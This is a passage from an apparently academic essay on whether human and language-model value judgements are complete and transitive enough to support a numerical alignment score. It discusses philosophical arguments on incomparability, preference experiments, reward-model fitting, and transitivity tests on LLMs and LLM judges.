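If the frank and kind replies were equally good, anything better than the kind one would also be better than the frank one. The kinder reply is better than the kind one, so it would also be better than the frank one, which contradicts premise 3. So the frank and kind replies are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better, which means completeness is false.

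Numbers can't represent these comparisons either, just as they couldn't for Fishburn's three grants. The frank and kind replies would need the same number, so giving the kinder reply a higher number would wrongly rank it above the frank one.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, trace the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who applied it to preferences in 1974, and to Raz, who applied it to value in 1985. The standard example, which Chang adapted from Raz, compares a career as a clarinettist with one as a lawyer. Someone who can't say which career is better probably still can't after the clarinettist gets another ten dollars.

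Premise 2 is hard to deny, as long as the extra sentence is true and doesn't distract the writer from the hint about the dialogue. Premises 1 and 3 depend on each other. If the conflict between honesty and kindness prevents us from ranking the original pair, one more warm sentence is unlikely to resolve it.

Dorr and colleagues suspect that the argument proves too much. If the chair of a hiring committee calls two candidates' CVs equally good, it seems pedantic to object that one more teaching assistantship would have made one of them better. They suggest that "equally good" often has a coarse meaning, on which small differences don't count, and that the argument switches from this meaning to a fine one. On a coarse scale, all three replies might get a 5, and premise 2 would be false. On a fine scale, premise 2 is true, but it's no longer obvious that the frank and kind replies are equally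 good. The argument might therefore not rule out a score with only a few grades, although adding enough warm sentences would eventually raise a reply to the next grade.

### Four explanations of the gap

Raz accepts the premises in such cases and concludes that the options are incomparable. If he is right, no single number per reply can represent the value ordering faithfully, though one-way numbers like Fishburn's remain possible, such as 4 for the kind reply, 5 for the frank one and 6 for the kinder one. The assistant still has to send a reply, and Chang argues that choosing between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. Widespread incomparability would then leave much of what we do without rational justification.

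Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth way for two things to compare. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would call two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable, because they had overlooked the relation of being equally good. In Chang's view, philosophers who recognise only better, worse and equal may have made the same mistake, and the options in hard cases may be "on a par". Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, even argued that no two bearers of value are incomparable.

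Parity may allow choices to be justified, but it doesn't allow a single number to represent how good each option is. The frank reply is on a par with both the kind reply and the kinder one, yet the kinder reply is better than the kind one. Two numbers are either equal or one is greater, and parity can't be equality, because two numbers that both equal a third must equal each other. Dorr and colleagues count Chang as a believer in incomparability in their sense, since neither of two options on a par is at least as good as the other, so Chang's view has the same consequence for measurement as Raz's.

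John Broome argued in 1997 that these cases are vague. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs separate a bald man from one who isn't bald, and "better" may likewise have no exact boundary. His argument relies on what he called the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose a long series of replies, each slightly kinder than the one before, starts clearly worse than the frank reply and ends clearly better. If the replies in the middle were incomparable with the frank one, there should be a reply somewhere beyond them for which it is unclear whether it is better than the frank one. But it is false that the frank reply is better than this one, so by the principle this one is better, which contradicts its being unclear. Incomparability would therefore need a sharp boundary, and Broome thought it more plausible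 that the whole middle zone is vague.

Chang objects to the principle on the grounds that a slight advantage settles a comparison only where a common unit exists, as when a feather tips a pair of scales. Dorr and colleagues, who also favour vagueness, give a counterexample involving actual weight. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is not yet definite whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier, so by the principle the statue is heavier. But the statue is certainly not heavier than the original bronze plus the crown, and by the same reasoning it must be lighter than the two combined. The statue would then have to include only part of the crown, which is absurd.

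The vagueness explanation doesn't depend on Broome's principle, however. If it is right, we could make "better" precise in many ways, each of which would give a complete ordering. Some would rank the frank reply above both of the others, some below both, and a few between them. A developer could choose one of these orderings and get a valid ordinal score from it. But someone else could choose another without misusing "better", and the two scores would disagree about the cases in which honesty and kindness conflict.

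Ignorance is the explanation most favorable to measurement. Dorr and colleagues argue that everyone, including irrational people, has complete preferences, and that the small-improvement argument confuses having no known preference with having no preference. If they are right, a number exists for each option and people just don't know it. Ignorance clearly explains some cases. A rater who doesn't know whether the novelist is thick-skinned lacks a fact that could settle which reply is better. The explanation seems less convincing when the rater knows the novelist well, has read the chapter and both replies, and is still stuck, because it is hard to say what fact is missing. Some philosophers answer that vagueness is itself a form of ignorance, since a sharp boundary exists that nobody can find, but such a boundary wouldn't help anyone design a score.

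### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues give a more general argument, based on how comparative words work. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" seems valid. But if the two papers could be incomparable, the premise might be true and the conclusion false. Inferences of this form seem valid for every comparative, including ones made from invented adjectives, and the simplest explanation is that any two things a comparative applies to at all are comparable. Dorr and colleagues also consider a rival explanation, that speakers who use "better" take for granted that the items are comparable. But speakers don't seem to do this, since we can happily say "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−" while doubting that the two papers can be ranked.

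Another of their arguments uses the principle that if x is good and y isn't, then x is better than y, which they call Strong Monotonicity. Suppose the kind reply isn't good, but adding the warm sentence makes it good. If the frank reply is good, it is better than the kind reply, and premise 1 is false. If the frank reply isn't good, the kind reply with the added sentence is better than it, and premise 3 is false. Either way, the small-improvement argument fails for these three replies.

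A defender of incomparability could say that two options can be incomparable except when one is good and the other is not. But similar lines separate the very good from the merely good, and the extremely good from the very good, and speakers move these lines from one conversation to the next. If options on opposite sides of any such line must be comparable, few pairs of options can be incomparable.

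*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. Anyone who agrees and doesn't want to limit where incomparability can occur must presumably give up the principle that good things are better than things that aren't good, at least near the line between the two. Perhaps a reply just kind enough to count as good needn't be better than one just too harsh to count. This is hard to accept, because "a good career is better than one that isn't good" sounds like a truism. Giving up premises 1 and 3 is also hard to accept, and it isn't clear which is harder.

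The argument from language doesn't cover phrases that join several qualities, and "aligned" may stand for such a phrase. Dorr and colleagues accept that one book can be more edifying than another but less entertaining, so neither is at least as "edifying and entertaining" as the other. They don't count such joint phrases as genuine comparatives. Developers often explain "aligned" as "helpful, honest and harmless". If the word is only shorthand for that list, the logic of comparatives doesn't guarantee that any two systems are comparable in alignment. The guarantee would apply only if "aligned" expressed a single gradable quality, as "healthy" seems to.

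Even if all options were comparable, that would help us measure alignment less than one might hope. Dorr and colleagues attribute most apparent gaps in comparability to vagueness. They think it is no more incredible that there is one correct way to weigh the dimensions than that one extra cent can make a career good. But raters can't report the correct weights if those weights are hidden from them.

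A value monist would reject the argument at an earlier stage, because monists hold that a single quantity underlies all values. A common candidate is valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. On this view, honesty and kindness matter only because of the experiences they lead to. The frank reply may ruin an afternoon but lead to a better second novel, while the kind reply may be pleasant to hear but lead to years of rejection letters. If each future has a definite total valence, then either one total is larger or the two are equal, and the options seem incomparable only because we don't know the totals.

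But even if there is only one kind of value, it may not be a single quantity. Derek Parfit, whom Dorr and colleagues quote, thought that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in length and intensity, there is no precise truth about which is worse. If he was right, a small-improvement argument could be made about pains alone. Monism also tends to change the question from what people value to what is good. Some people want to know the truth even when it will make them miserable, so they don't rank options by valence. A score based on valence would measure how well a system fits a theory of what is good. That could be well worth knowing, but many of the people whose values are at stake don't accept the theory.

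### Do money pumps require completeness?

Some decision theorists argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can end up worse off through a series of trades, none of which it has any reason to refuse. Suppose the assistant has drafted the kinder reply and considers replacing it with the frank one. It has no preference between them, so it may switch. For the same reason, it may then replace the frank reply with the kind one. It ends up with the kind reply, which is worse than the kinder one it started with. If it would pay a little to change the kind reply back into the kinder one, somebody could use it as a money pump by repeating the cycle and collecting a payment each time.

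However, the agent doesn't have to make these trades, because its preferences permit each swap but don't require it. It can also follow a rule never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up. An agent that has given up the kinder reply would then refuse the kind one and keep the frank one.

One objection is that the agent's decision now depends on its past. An agent that had never drafted the kinder reply could move from the frank reply to the kind one without breaking the rule. Someone who thinks only the future should affect a choice will find this irrational, but in many ordinary cases what a person has already turned down seems relevant.

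In these trades, the agent that follows the rule acts as if it had already ranked the frank reply above the kind one. With a different first draft, it might have acted as if it had ranked them the other way. So the money pump shows, at most, that an agent's choices over time should fit some complete ordering. It doesn't show that the person or agent had that ordering beforehand, and a score based on that ordering would partly measure which options came up first.

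### Experiments that let people say they don't know

Whether people's preferences are incomplete is partly an empirical question, but it's hard to study because most experiments make subjects choose. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people recruited online to compare 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. Each gamble paid one sum if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it wasn't. Subjects could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know how to rank them.

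The experimenters gave subjects a reason to answer carefully by paying them according to an algorithm that used their answers to estimate which of two further gambles they would prefer. The estimate excluded "don't know" answers, so subjects who were unsure about a comparison could keep it from distorting the result.

About 39% of subjects said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who ever gave this answer did so an average of 3.3 times out of 50. They seem to have distinguished it from indifference. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to answer "don't know" when a gamble was very unlike the reference gamble, and to report indifference when it was more similar. We would expect this from the small-improvement argument, since its examples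 always involve options that are good in very different ways. When the experimenters hid some of the payoffs or turned them into complicated formulas for a new group of 200 people, the share who ever said they didn't know rose to 76%.

Incomplete preferences could come from uncertainty about the chances or from uncertainty about one's own tastes. Telling new subjects the exact probabilities barely changed the result, and 37% still said at least once that they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that uncertainty about tastes matters more.

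The same subjects also made all the comparisons in a forced version, where they had to choose. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated in the free version. In total, 98% of subjects showed some sign of incompleteness, meaning that they reversed a preference or said they didn't know. This is much weaker evidence than the 39%, because each subject stated roughly 45 strict preferences. A person with complete preferences who made a random slip in one of every ten answers would have about a 99% chance of at least one reversal.

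Nielsen and Rigotti concede that some reversals may come from random choice. In support of their reading, they find that subjects reversed themselves most on the comparisons that other subjects said they couldn't make, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. But these correlations could also arise if subjects make more mistakes, and feel less sure, when two gambles are nearly equal in value.

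Forced choices also violated transitivity more often, at about 4.0%, compared with 1.7% for the strict preferences in the free version. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found something similar with real goods. They asked people to choose between headsets and let some pay a small cost to postpone the decision until the end of the experiment. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35% of subjects used this option and that choices were more consistent when people could defer.

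Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, criticise both designs. People may defer because their preferences are changing, they like to keep their options open, or they want time to learn more. The algorithm doesn't strictly reward honest answers, and a subject who would most like to toss a coin cannot teach it that. In their own experiment, which is indirect, subjects bet on which of two shapes is larger and may randomise between the two bets. For each shape, they also state what chance of winning the same prize would be as good as betting on that shape, and may give a range.

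The method is to work out which answers someone with complete preferences could give, then look for answers outside that set. A person who is sure of the odds gives each shape an exact probability, and the two add up to 100%. Someone who gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes and then splits the bet evenly fits neither this pattern nor much more flexible models of complete preferences. Halevy and colleagues find that many choices fit the standard model. Those that don't are almost always inconsistent with the usual models of caution about unknown odds, and often with a very general class of complete preferences.

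This is probably the cleanest evidence that some preferences are incomplete, but it concerns only beliefs. Everyone in the experiment wants the same prize and is unsure which shape will win it. No one in these studies had to weigh honesty against kindness. The estimates also vary with the method, and in earlier work that Nielsen and Rigotti review, the share of subjects who showed indecision or imprecise preferences ranges from about 10% to 87%. It seems fairly safe to conclude that many people have some gaps in their preferences, and that these gaps are rare in simple choices about money and become more common as the options get harder to compare.

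### What a forced choice looks like to a reward model

Preference data for language models often come from raters who must choose between two replies. Suppose the raters split evenly between a frank reply and a kind one. They may all think the two are equally good, they may all be unable to rank them, or half may firmly prefer one and half the other. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two replies equal rewards in all three cases.

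Developers can help tell these cases apart by slightly improving one reply. Suppose they make the kind reply kinder, and 95% of raters choose the new version over the old one. They can then ask the same raters to compare the kinder reply with the frank one, and to compare the original kind and frank replies again.

| What lies behind the even split | The kinder reply against the frank one | The same rater, asked again about the original pair |
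|---|---|---|
| Indifference | About 95% choose the kinder reply | Often answers differently |
| Incomparability | Still close to an even split | Often answers differently |
| Disagreement | Still close to an even split | Usually answers the same way |

The improvement identifies indifference but can't separate incomparability from disagreement, so the question has to be repeated. The method can still fail if raters remember their first answer or adopt a habit, such as always choosing frankness when in doubt. A rater who is guessing because of ignorance or vagueness will also look like one who faces incomparable options. A "can't say" button would add useful information, as it did for Nielsen and Rigotti, as long as raters don't press it just to save effort.

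If developers train a reward model on all three comparisons without checking them, it will rank the replies even where the raters did not. Suppose the frank reply splits evenly with each of the others, and the kinder reply beats the kind one by 95% to 5%. This badly violates the condition that Suppes and Zinnes describe, under which the two even splits imply even odds between the kind and kinder replies, not odds of nineteen to one. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths predict that the kinder reply beats the frank one 66% of the time, as the frank one does the kind one, and that the kinder reply beats the kind one 79% of the time. The raters expressed neither of the first two preferences, and they expressed the third more strongly than the model predicts. A system that always chose the reply with the highest reward would still send the kinder reply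 every time.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general result, that a person who has to choose between incomparable options looks imperfectly rational to the learner. Suppose a rater can rank 70 pairs out of 100 and tosses a coin for the other 30. A complete ranking that agrees with the rater on all 70 will still match only about half of the coin tosses, so the rater will appear to make mistakes about 15% of the time. The rater made no mistakes, because those 30 pairs had no right answer. With more data of the same kind, the learner can estimate the apparent error rate more precisely but can't identify its cause.

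Economists face the same difficulty when they know only how many people chose each option. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, so some pairs can't be ranked. The share of people who chose each option then only bounds the distribution of these utilities in the population. With an instrumental variable, which is roughly an outside factor that shifts people's choices without changing their preferences, researchers can sometimes reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. The paper applies this method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Developers could try something similar to estimate how much of the noise in their data comes from incomplete preferences.

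Kangyu Wang argued in 2025 that AI agents which pursue several objectives can't recognise hard choices because they are designed as optimisers. If an agent combines honesty and kindness into a weighted total, the frank reply might score 0.71 and the kind one 0.70, and the agent sends the frank one without recognising that the choice may be hard. If it keeps the objectives separate, it can find the options that no other option beats on every objective. But many of those are easy to choose between, for example when a tiny loss of kindness brings a huge gain in honesty, so this method doesn't identify the hard choices either.

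Wang considers recognising a hard choice only half of the solution. People sometimes resolve such a choice by deciding what they want to stand for, as a teacher might decide to be someone who always tells students the truth. An agent that did this would be changing its own objectives, and its developers would have to decide whether to allow that. Otherwise, the agent could pick arbitrarily or ask a person, who may not be available in time and may not be able to rank the options either.

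## Whether value judgements form a consistent ranking

Even a person who can compare any two options may prefer a frank reply to a kind one, the kind one to a funny one, and the funny one to the frank one. These preferences go in a circle, which violates transitivity, so no scores for the three replies can match them. Researchers can look for circles by having people compare every pair of options. But people who face the same choice twice often choose differently, so a circle in the data may only mean that they changed their minds between questions.

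*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses a story to show that a person's choices can be circular in total even when each one follows a transitive ranking. A student, Jim, meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She chooses whichever is closer to the building where she teaches that day, so her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. After 30 offers of each pair, she has chosen A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times.

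Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Nobody who followed a ranking each day could make these choices, even if the ranking changed from day to day, although they look more orderly because most of them agree with the order ABC. Such an adviser could rank B above A on at most 10% of days, and C above B on at most another 10%. On the remaining days, at least 80% of the total, the ranking would be ABC, so the adviser would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

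### Four standards of consistency

Researchers use several probabilistic versions of transitivity, and the same set of choices can satisfy one and violate another. Let P(x, y) be the chance that someone who must choose between x and y picks x.

- Weak utility model: there is a single ranking such that, in every pair, the person picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
- High-certainty model: there is a single ranking such that, in every pair, the person picks the higher-ranked option at least 90% of the time.
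- Random utility model: for each choice, the person draws a transitive ranking at random from some mixture of rankings and follows it. With up to five options, this is possible exactly when P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1 for any three options in any order. Larger sets of options bring further conditions.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least one half, then P(x, z) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

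Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever each option has a fixed score and the person chooses the option with the higher score after independent random noise from the same distribution is added to each. The Bradley–Terry model is one such model.

The table applies all four standards to three options, x, y and z.

| Example | P(x, y) | P(y, z) | P(x, z) | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility | Strong transitivity |
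|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The other adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Kinder, kind and frank replies | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.55 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| An almost fixed ranking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed scores with equal noise | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

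For the other adviser, the sum in the random utility condition is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit. The three replies are like those in the small-improvement argument. Nearly all raters prefer the kinder reply to the kind one, but they can hardly choose between the frank reply and either of the others. Strong transitivity would require at least 95% of raters to prefer the kinder reply to the frank one. So choices can violate strong transitivity without forming a circle, just because some pairs are easier to compare than others.

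The almost fixed ranking does not fit the random utility model because, if x always beats y and y always beats z, every ranking in the mixture must be xyz, which rules out even a rare choice of z over x.

The weak utility model matters most for putting numbers on values. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) call it weak stochastic transitivity and note that it holds if and only if there is a function u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when P(x, y) ≥ ½. Fitting only the random utility model guarantees a collection of rankings, each with its own numbers, rather than a single function u.

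### Circular choices in people

The best-known evidence of circular preferences comes from a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. He offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five, in which a larger prize always came with a smaller chance of winning. In a later version with updated prizes, the gambles range from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $22.40. The chances in neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24, so a person might ignore the difference and choose the larger prize each time. The difference between the first and last gambles is harder to ignore, so the same person might prefer the last one for its better chance, which would make their preferences circular.

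Tversky selected eight volunteers from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to intransitive choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. He had them compare each pair of gambles 20 times, and counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more often than not. He concluded that people's preferences could be intransitive.

By the same criterion, Jim misjudged his adviser. Tversky's statistics were also faulty. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of the violations he reported was statistically significant under the correct test. Regenwetter and colleagues then compared the data with the random utility model. Six of the eight people violated its inequalities, but chance could easily explain five of those cases. Most readers seem to have missed the correction, since Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer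 than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student compared every pair 20 times in three sets of gambles, including one with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, showed statistically significant violations of the random utility model. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce two or three. The test could detect violations. In simulations, it rejected about 77% of data sets generated from randomly chosen patterns outside the model.

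In 2005, however, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models of Tversky's data and found the most support for Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixtures of rankings, but they concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain their own data. Their results show that we don't need circular preferences to explain these choices, but don't rule out that some people have them.

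The random utility model can fit very erratic choices. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe and reports that their preferences shifted but remained transitive.

Choices between gambles for small prizes may not be good evidence about moral values. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, ran what they describe as the first mathematically correct test of transitivity for moral preferences. The choices of all 28 participants were consistent with the weak utility model, so a single ranking with some noise could describe each person's choices. A version of this model that allowed only low error rates did poorly. The choices were also consistent with the random utility model, which a Bayesian comparison favoured.

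This gives fairly good support for assigning numbers to one person's moral values, though the numbers would describe that person only loosely. Suppose someone follows their own ranking in 75% of their choices. A system that had learned the ranking perfectly would agree with only 75% of the person's choices. A developer who didn't know this might call the system 75% aligned, even though all of the disagreement comes from the person departing from their own ranking.

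### Consistent people and circular majorities

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks a frank reply first, a kind one second and a funny one third. Another ranks them kind, funny, frank, and a third ranks them funny, frank, kind. Two of the three raters prefer frank to kind, two prefer kind to funny, and two prefer funny to frank. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. The three tests of systems A, B and C formed the same kind of cycle, as would three people who each held one of the rankings that Jim's adviser had on three different days.

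A reward model gives each response a single number. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority's preferences form an ordinary ranking.

They also prove that, with at least three raters, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each response has a positive weight and that raters build their rankings at random from the top down, with heavier responses more likely to come early.

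If three equally weighted raters rank three responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%.

Real raters don't rank responses at random. Nearly all of them put a correct answer above gibberish, and the more they agree, the rarer cycles should be. The theorem allows for some agreement through the weights, but it guarantees only that at least one cycle exists. If that cycle involves three almost equally good responses out of 300, a reward model that gets them wrong could still be very useful. The theorem rules out a perfect numerical representation of majority preferences, but it doesn't establish how far typical reward models fall short of one.

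Liu and colleagues also show that, as the number of responses grows, there is usually no response that a majority prefers to every other. With three raters, the chance that such a response exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses. A system that always sends the response with the highest reward will then usually send one that a majority likes less than some other response.

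Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced one alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward with an estimate of how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Two language models are then trained against each other, each to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. For the frank, kind and funny replies, the best strategy is to send each a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the best strategy mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others by majority. A developer can therefore train on circular preferences without assuming that they form a ranking, but the method doesn't produce a number for how good each reply is.

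### Rankings in the choices of language models

Researchers have started running similar tests on language models. If a model's choices fit a ranking of outcomes, we can compare that ranking with a person's.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic results in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made the models choose the one they preferred. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

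They also fitted a utility model in which each outcome's utility has its own mean and variance. The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices more accurately as the models got larger. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

These results are evidence for something close to the weak utility model, because the accuracy measure counts only which option a model usually picks. The list is also very varied, and outcomes that differ a lot in value are easy to rank consistently. Song and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models on the gambles that Tversky and later experimenters designed to provoke circular choices, and found substantial violations of transitivity in many of the models.

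Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a much stricter test. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each:

- choosing the funnier of two jokes
- choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from an online experiment called the Moral Machine
- choosing the city with the larger population
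- choosing the isotope with the longer half-life

One study measured how far each model's choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For all seven models on all four tasks, the shortfall was larger than chance would produce if the model had one set of scores with equal noise, even with the prompt's wording and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

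Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ranking with noise can explain such choices holds only if the noise is the same for every option. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise in utilities differ between outcomes. Suppose x has a slightly higher average utility than y, but x's utility varies a lot while those of y and z hardly vary. The model might choose x over y 51% of the time, y over z 99% of the time, and x over z only 64% of the time. These choices violate strong transitivity, although they come from one ranking of average utilities.

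The violations also vary widely in size. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, the average shortfall was about nine percentage points more than chance would produce. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 of a percentage point, which is statistically detectable but would hardly matter in practice.

To explain the failures, Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several rankings and switches between them from answer to answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five noisy rankings and tested it on pairs they had held back. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved predictions most on the half-lives and Moral Machine tasks. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture put nearly all its weight on one ranking. Those eight also failed the strict test, so something other than a mixture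 must explain their failure. Unequal noise is an obvious candidate.

Even where a mixture of rankings fits better, it may not represent several sets of values. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations took about three rankings, although the question has a right answer. Two of them put Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, in third place, while the main one put it 41st out of 50. This looks more like muddled knowledge. The same pattern in the moral dilemmas could come from several coherent moral outlooks or from confusion, and the statistics alone can't distinguish them.

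Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five widely used models on wrongs that violate seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. In each question, a model had to say which of two acts was worse, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats or a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. The researchers took the acts from Clifford and colleagues (2015) and used that study's ratings to sort them into six groups, from severe wrongs to mild ones. Each group had one act per principle, which makes 21 pairs per group. They presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

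Under the weak utility model, 36 of the 60 sets could each be fitted by a single ranking. Chance would produce far fewer, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choice among seven options are transitive. Only eight sets met the 90% standard, six of them from GPT-5.2, and only 13 fitted the random utility model. The rankings were also fragile, since reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

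A consistent ranking also doesn't show that a model weighs moral values. If every question listed the principles in the same order, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. These four models put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as most people had done in the human study. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results list its averaged ranking for both orders of the fourth group.

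Averaging can create a fit with the random utility model but can never destroy one, because the model is a mixture of rankings and averaging such mixtures gives another. None of Gemini's 12 sets fitted the model, but their average did. Averaging can also destroy a fit with a single ranking. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set has P(x, y) = 0.9, P(y, z) = 0.6 and P(x, z) = 0.9, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same pairs. Each set fits a ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle in which x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

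It would be premature to conclude that people's moral judgements are more consistent than these language models' judgements. Wasson and colleagues cite the study of 28 people as one that also pooled answers across items, and most of the language models passed the same two tests on pooled data. The human study counted a mismatch as a failure only when it was too large to be sampling error, whereas Wasson and colleagues read exact probabilities from the language models and allowed no such margin.

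### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues reject a single noisy ranking and favour a mixture, but Wasson and colleagues find that a single ranking fits almost three times as often as a mixture. Most of the conflict probably comes from their different tests. For a single ranking to fit, Chawla and colleagues required strong stochastic transitivity, whereas Wasson and colleagues required only that the model pick the higher-ranked option at least half the time. Choices like the second adviser's meet only the weaker requirement.

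For mixtures, by contrast, Wasson and colleagues' test is stricter, because it requires an exact fit. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts choices better than one ranking does, so an approximate fit was enough. Any probabilities generated by their mixture would pass Wasson and colleagues' test, but real choices that come close to such a mixture can still fail. Llama 4 and GPT-5.2 each produced sets that followed one ranking with at least 90% certainty but did not fit the random utility model, like the almost fixed ranking in the table.

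The result for mixtures can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a language model favours its most likely answer. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two answers. Suppose a model chooses x over y with probability 0.80, y over z with 0.80 and x over z with 0.65. The sum in the random utility condition is 0.95, so the choices pass. At half the temperature, the probabilities become about 0.94, 0.94 and 0.78, the sum rises to about 1.1, and the choices fail. Halving the temperature can't change the weak utility result, because squaring the odds never moves a probability across one half. This is a good reason to give the 36 out of 60 more weight than the 13.

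The data differ too. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four prompts and both orders, and pooling makes a mixture easier to fit. They also let models reason where possible and recorded the answer that followed. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and used the probabilities of the first word or symbol of the answer. Reasoning may lead a model to different conclusions on different attempts, which could look like several rankings, or it may remove careless inconsistencies. Wasson and colleagues leave this question open. Running both sets of tests on the same answers, with and without reasoning, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

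### AI judges that disagree with themselves

Developers often use one language model to judge the responses of others, because human raters are slow and expensive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such judges are transitive on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions for comparing models. Each judge compared three models' responses to the same instruction, two at a time, and saw each pair in both orders.

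With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on about 8% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% whichever models it compared, slightly below the 25% expected from coin tosses. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo often can't distinguish the better response and relies on biases instead, such as favouring the response in a particular position.

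When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, they found no outright cycles among 20 models. Averaging seems easier to defend here, where a developer may want to know which model usually gives better responses, than in the moral dilemmas, where someone may want to know how a model will judge a particular case.

But the ranking still depended on how the developer used the averaged results. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often each one beats a fixed baseline model, and the order changed with the choice of baseline. Xu and colleagues instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This slightly raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' responses, from 95.0% to 96.4%. But the Bradley–Terry scores would have put the models in a single order even if the judge's preferences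 had been circular.

### What each failure means for an alignment score

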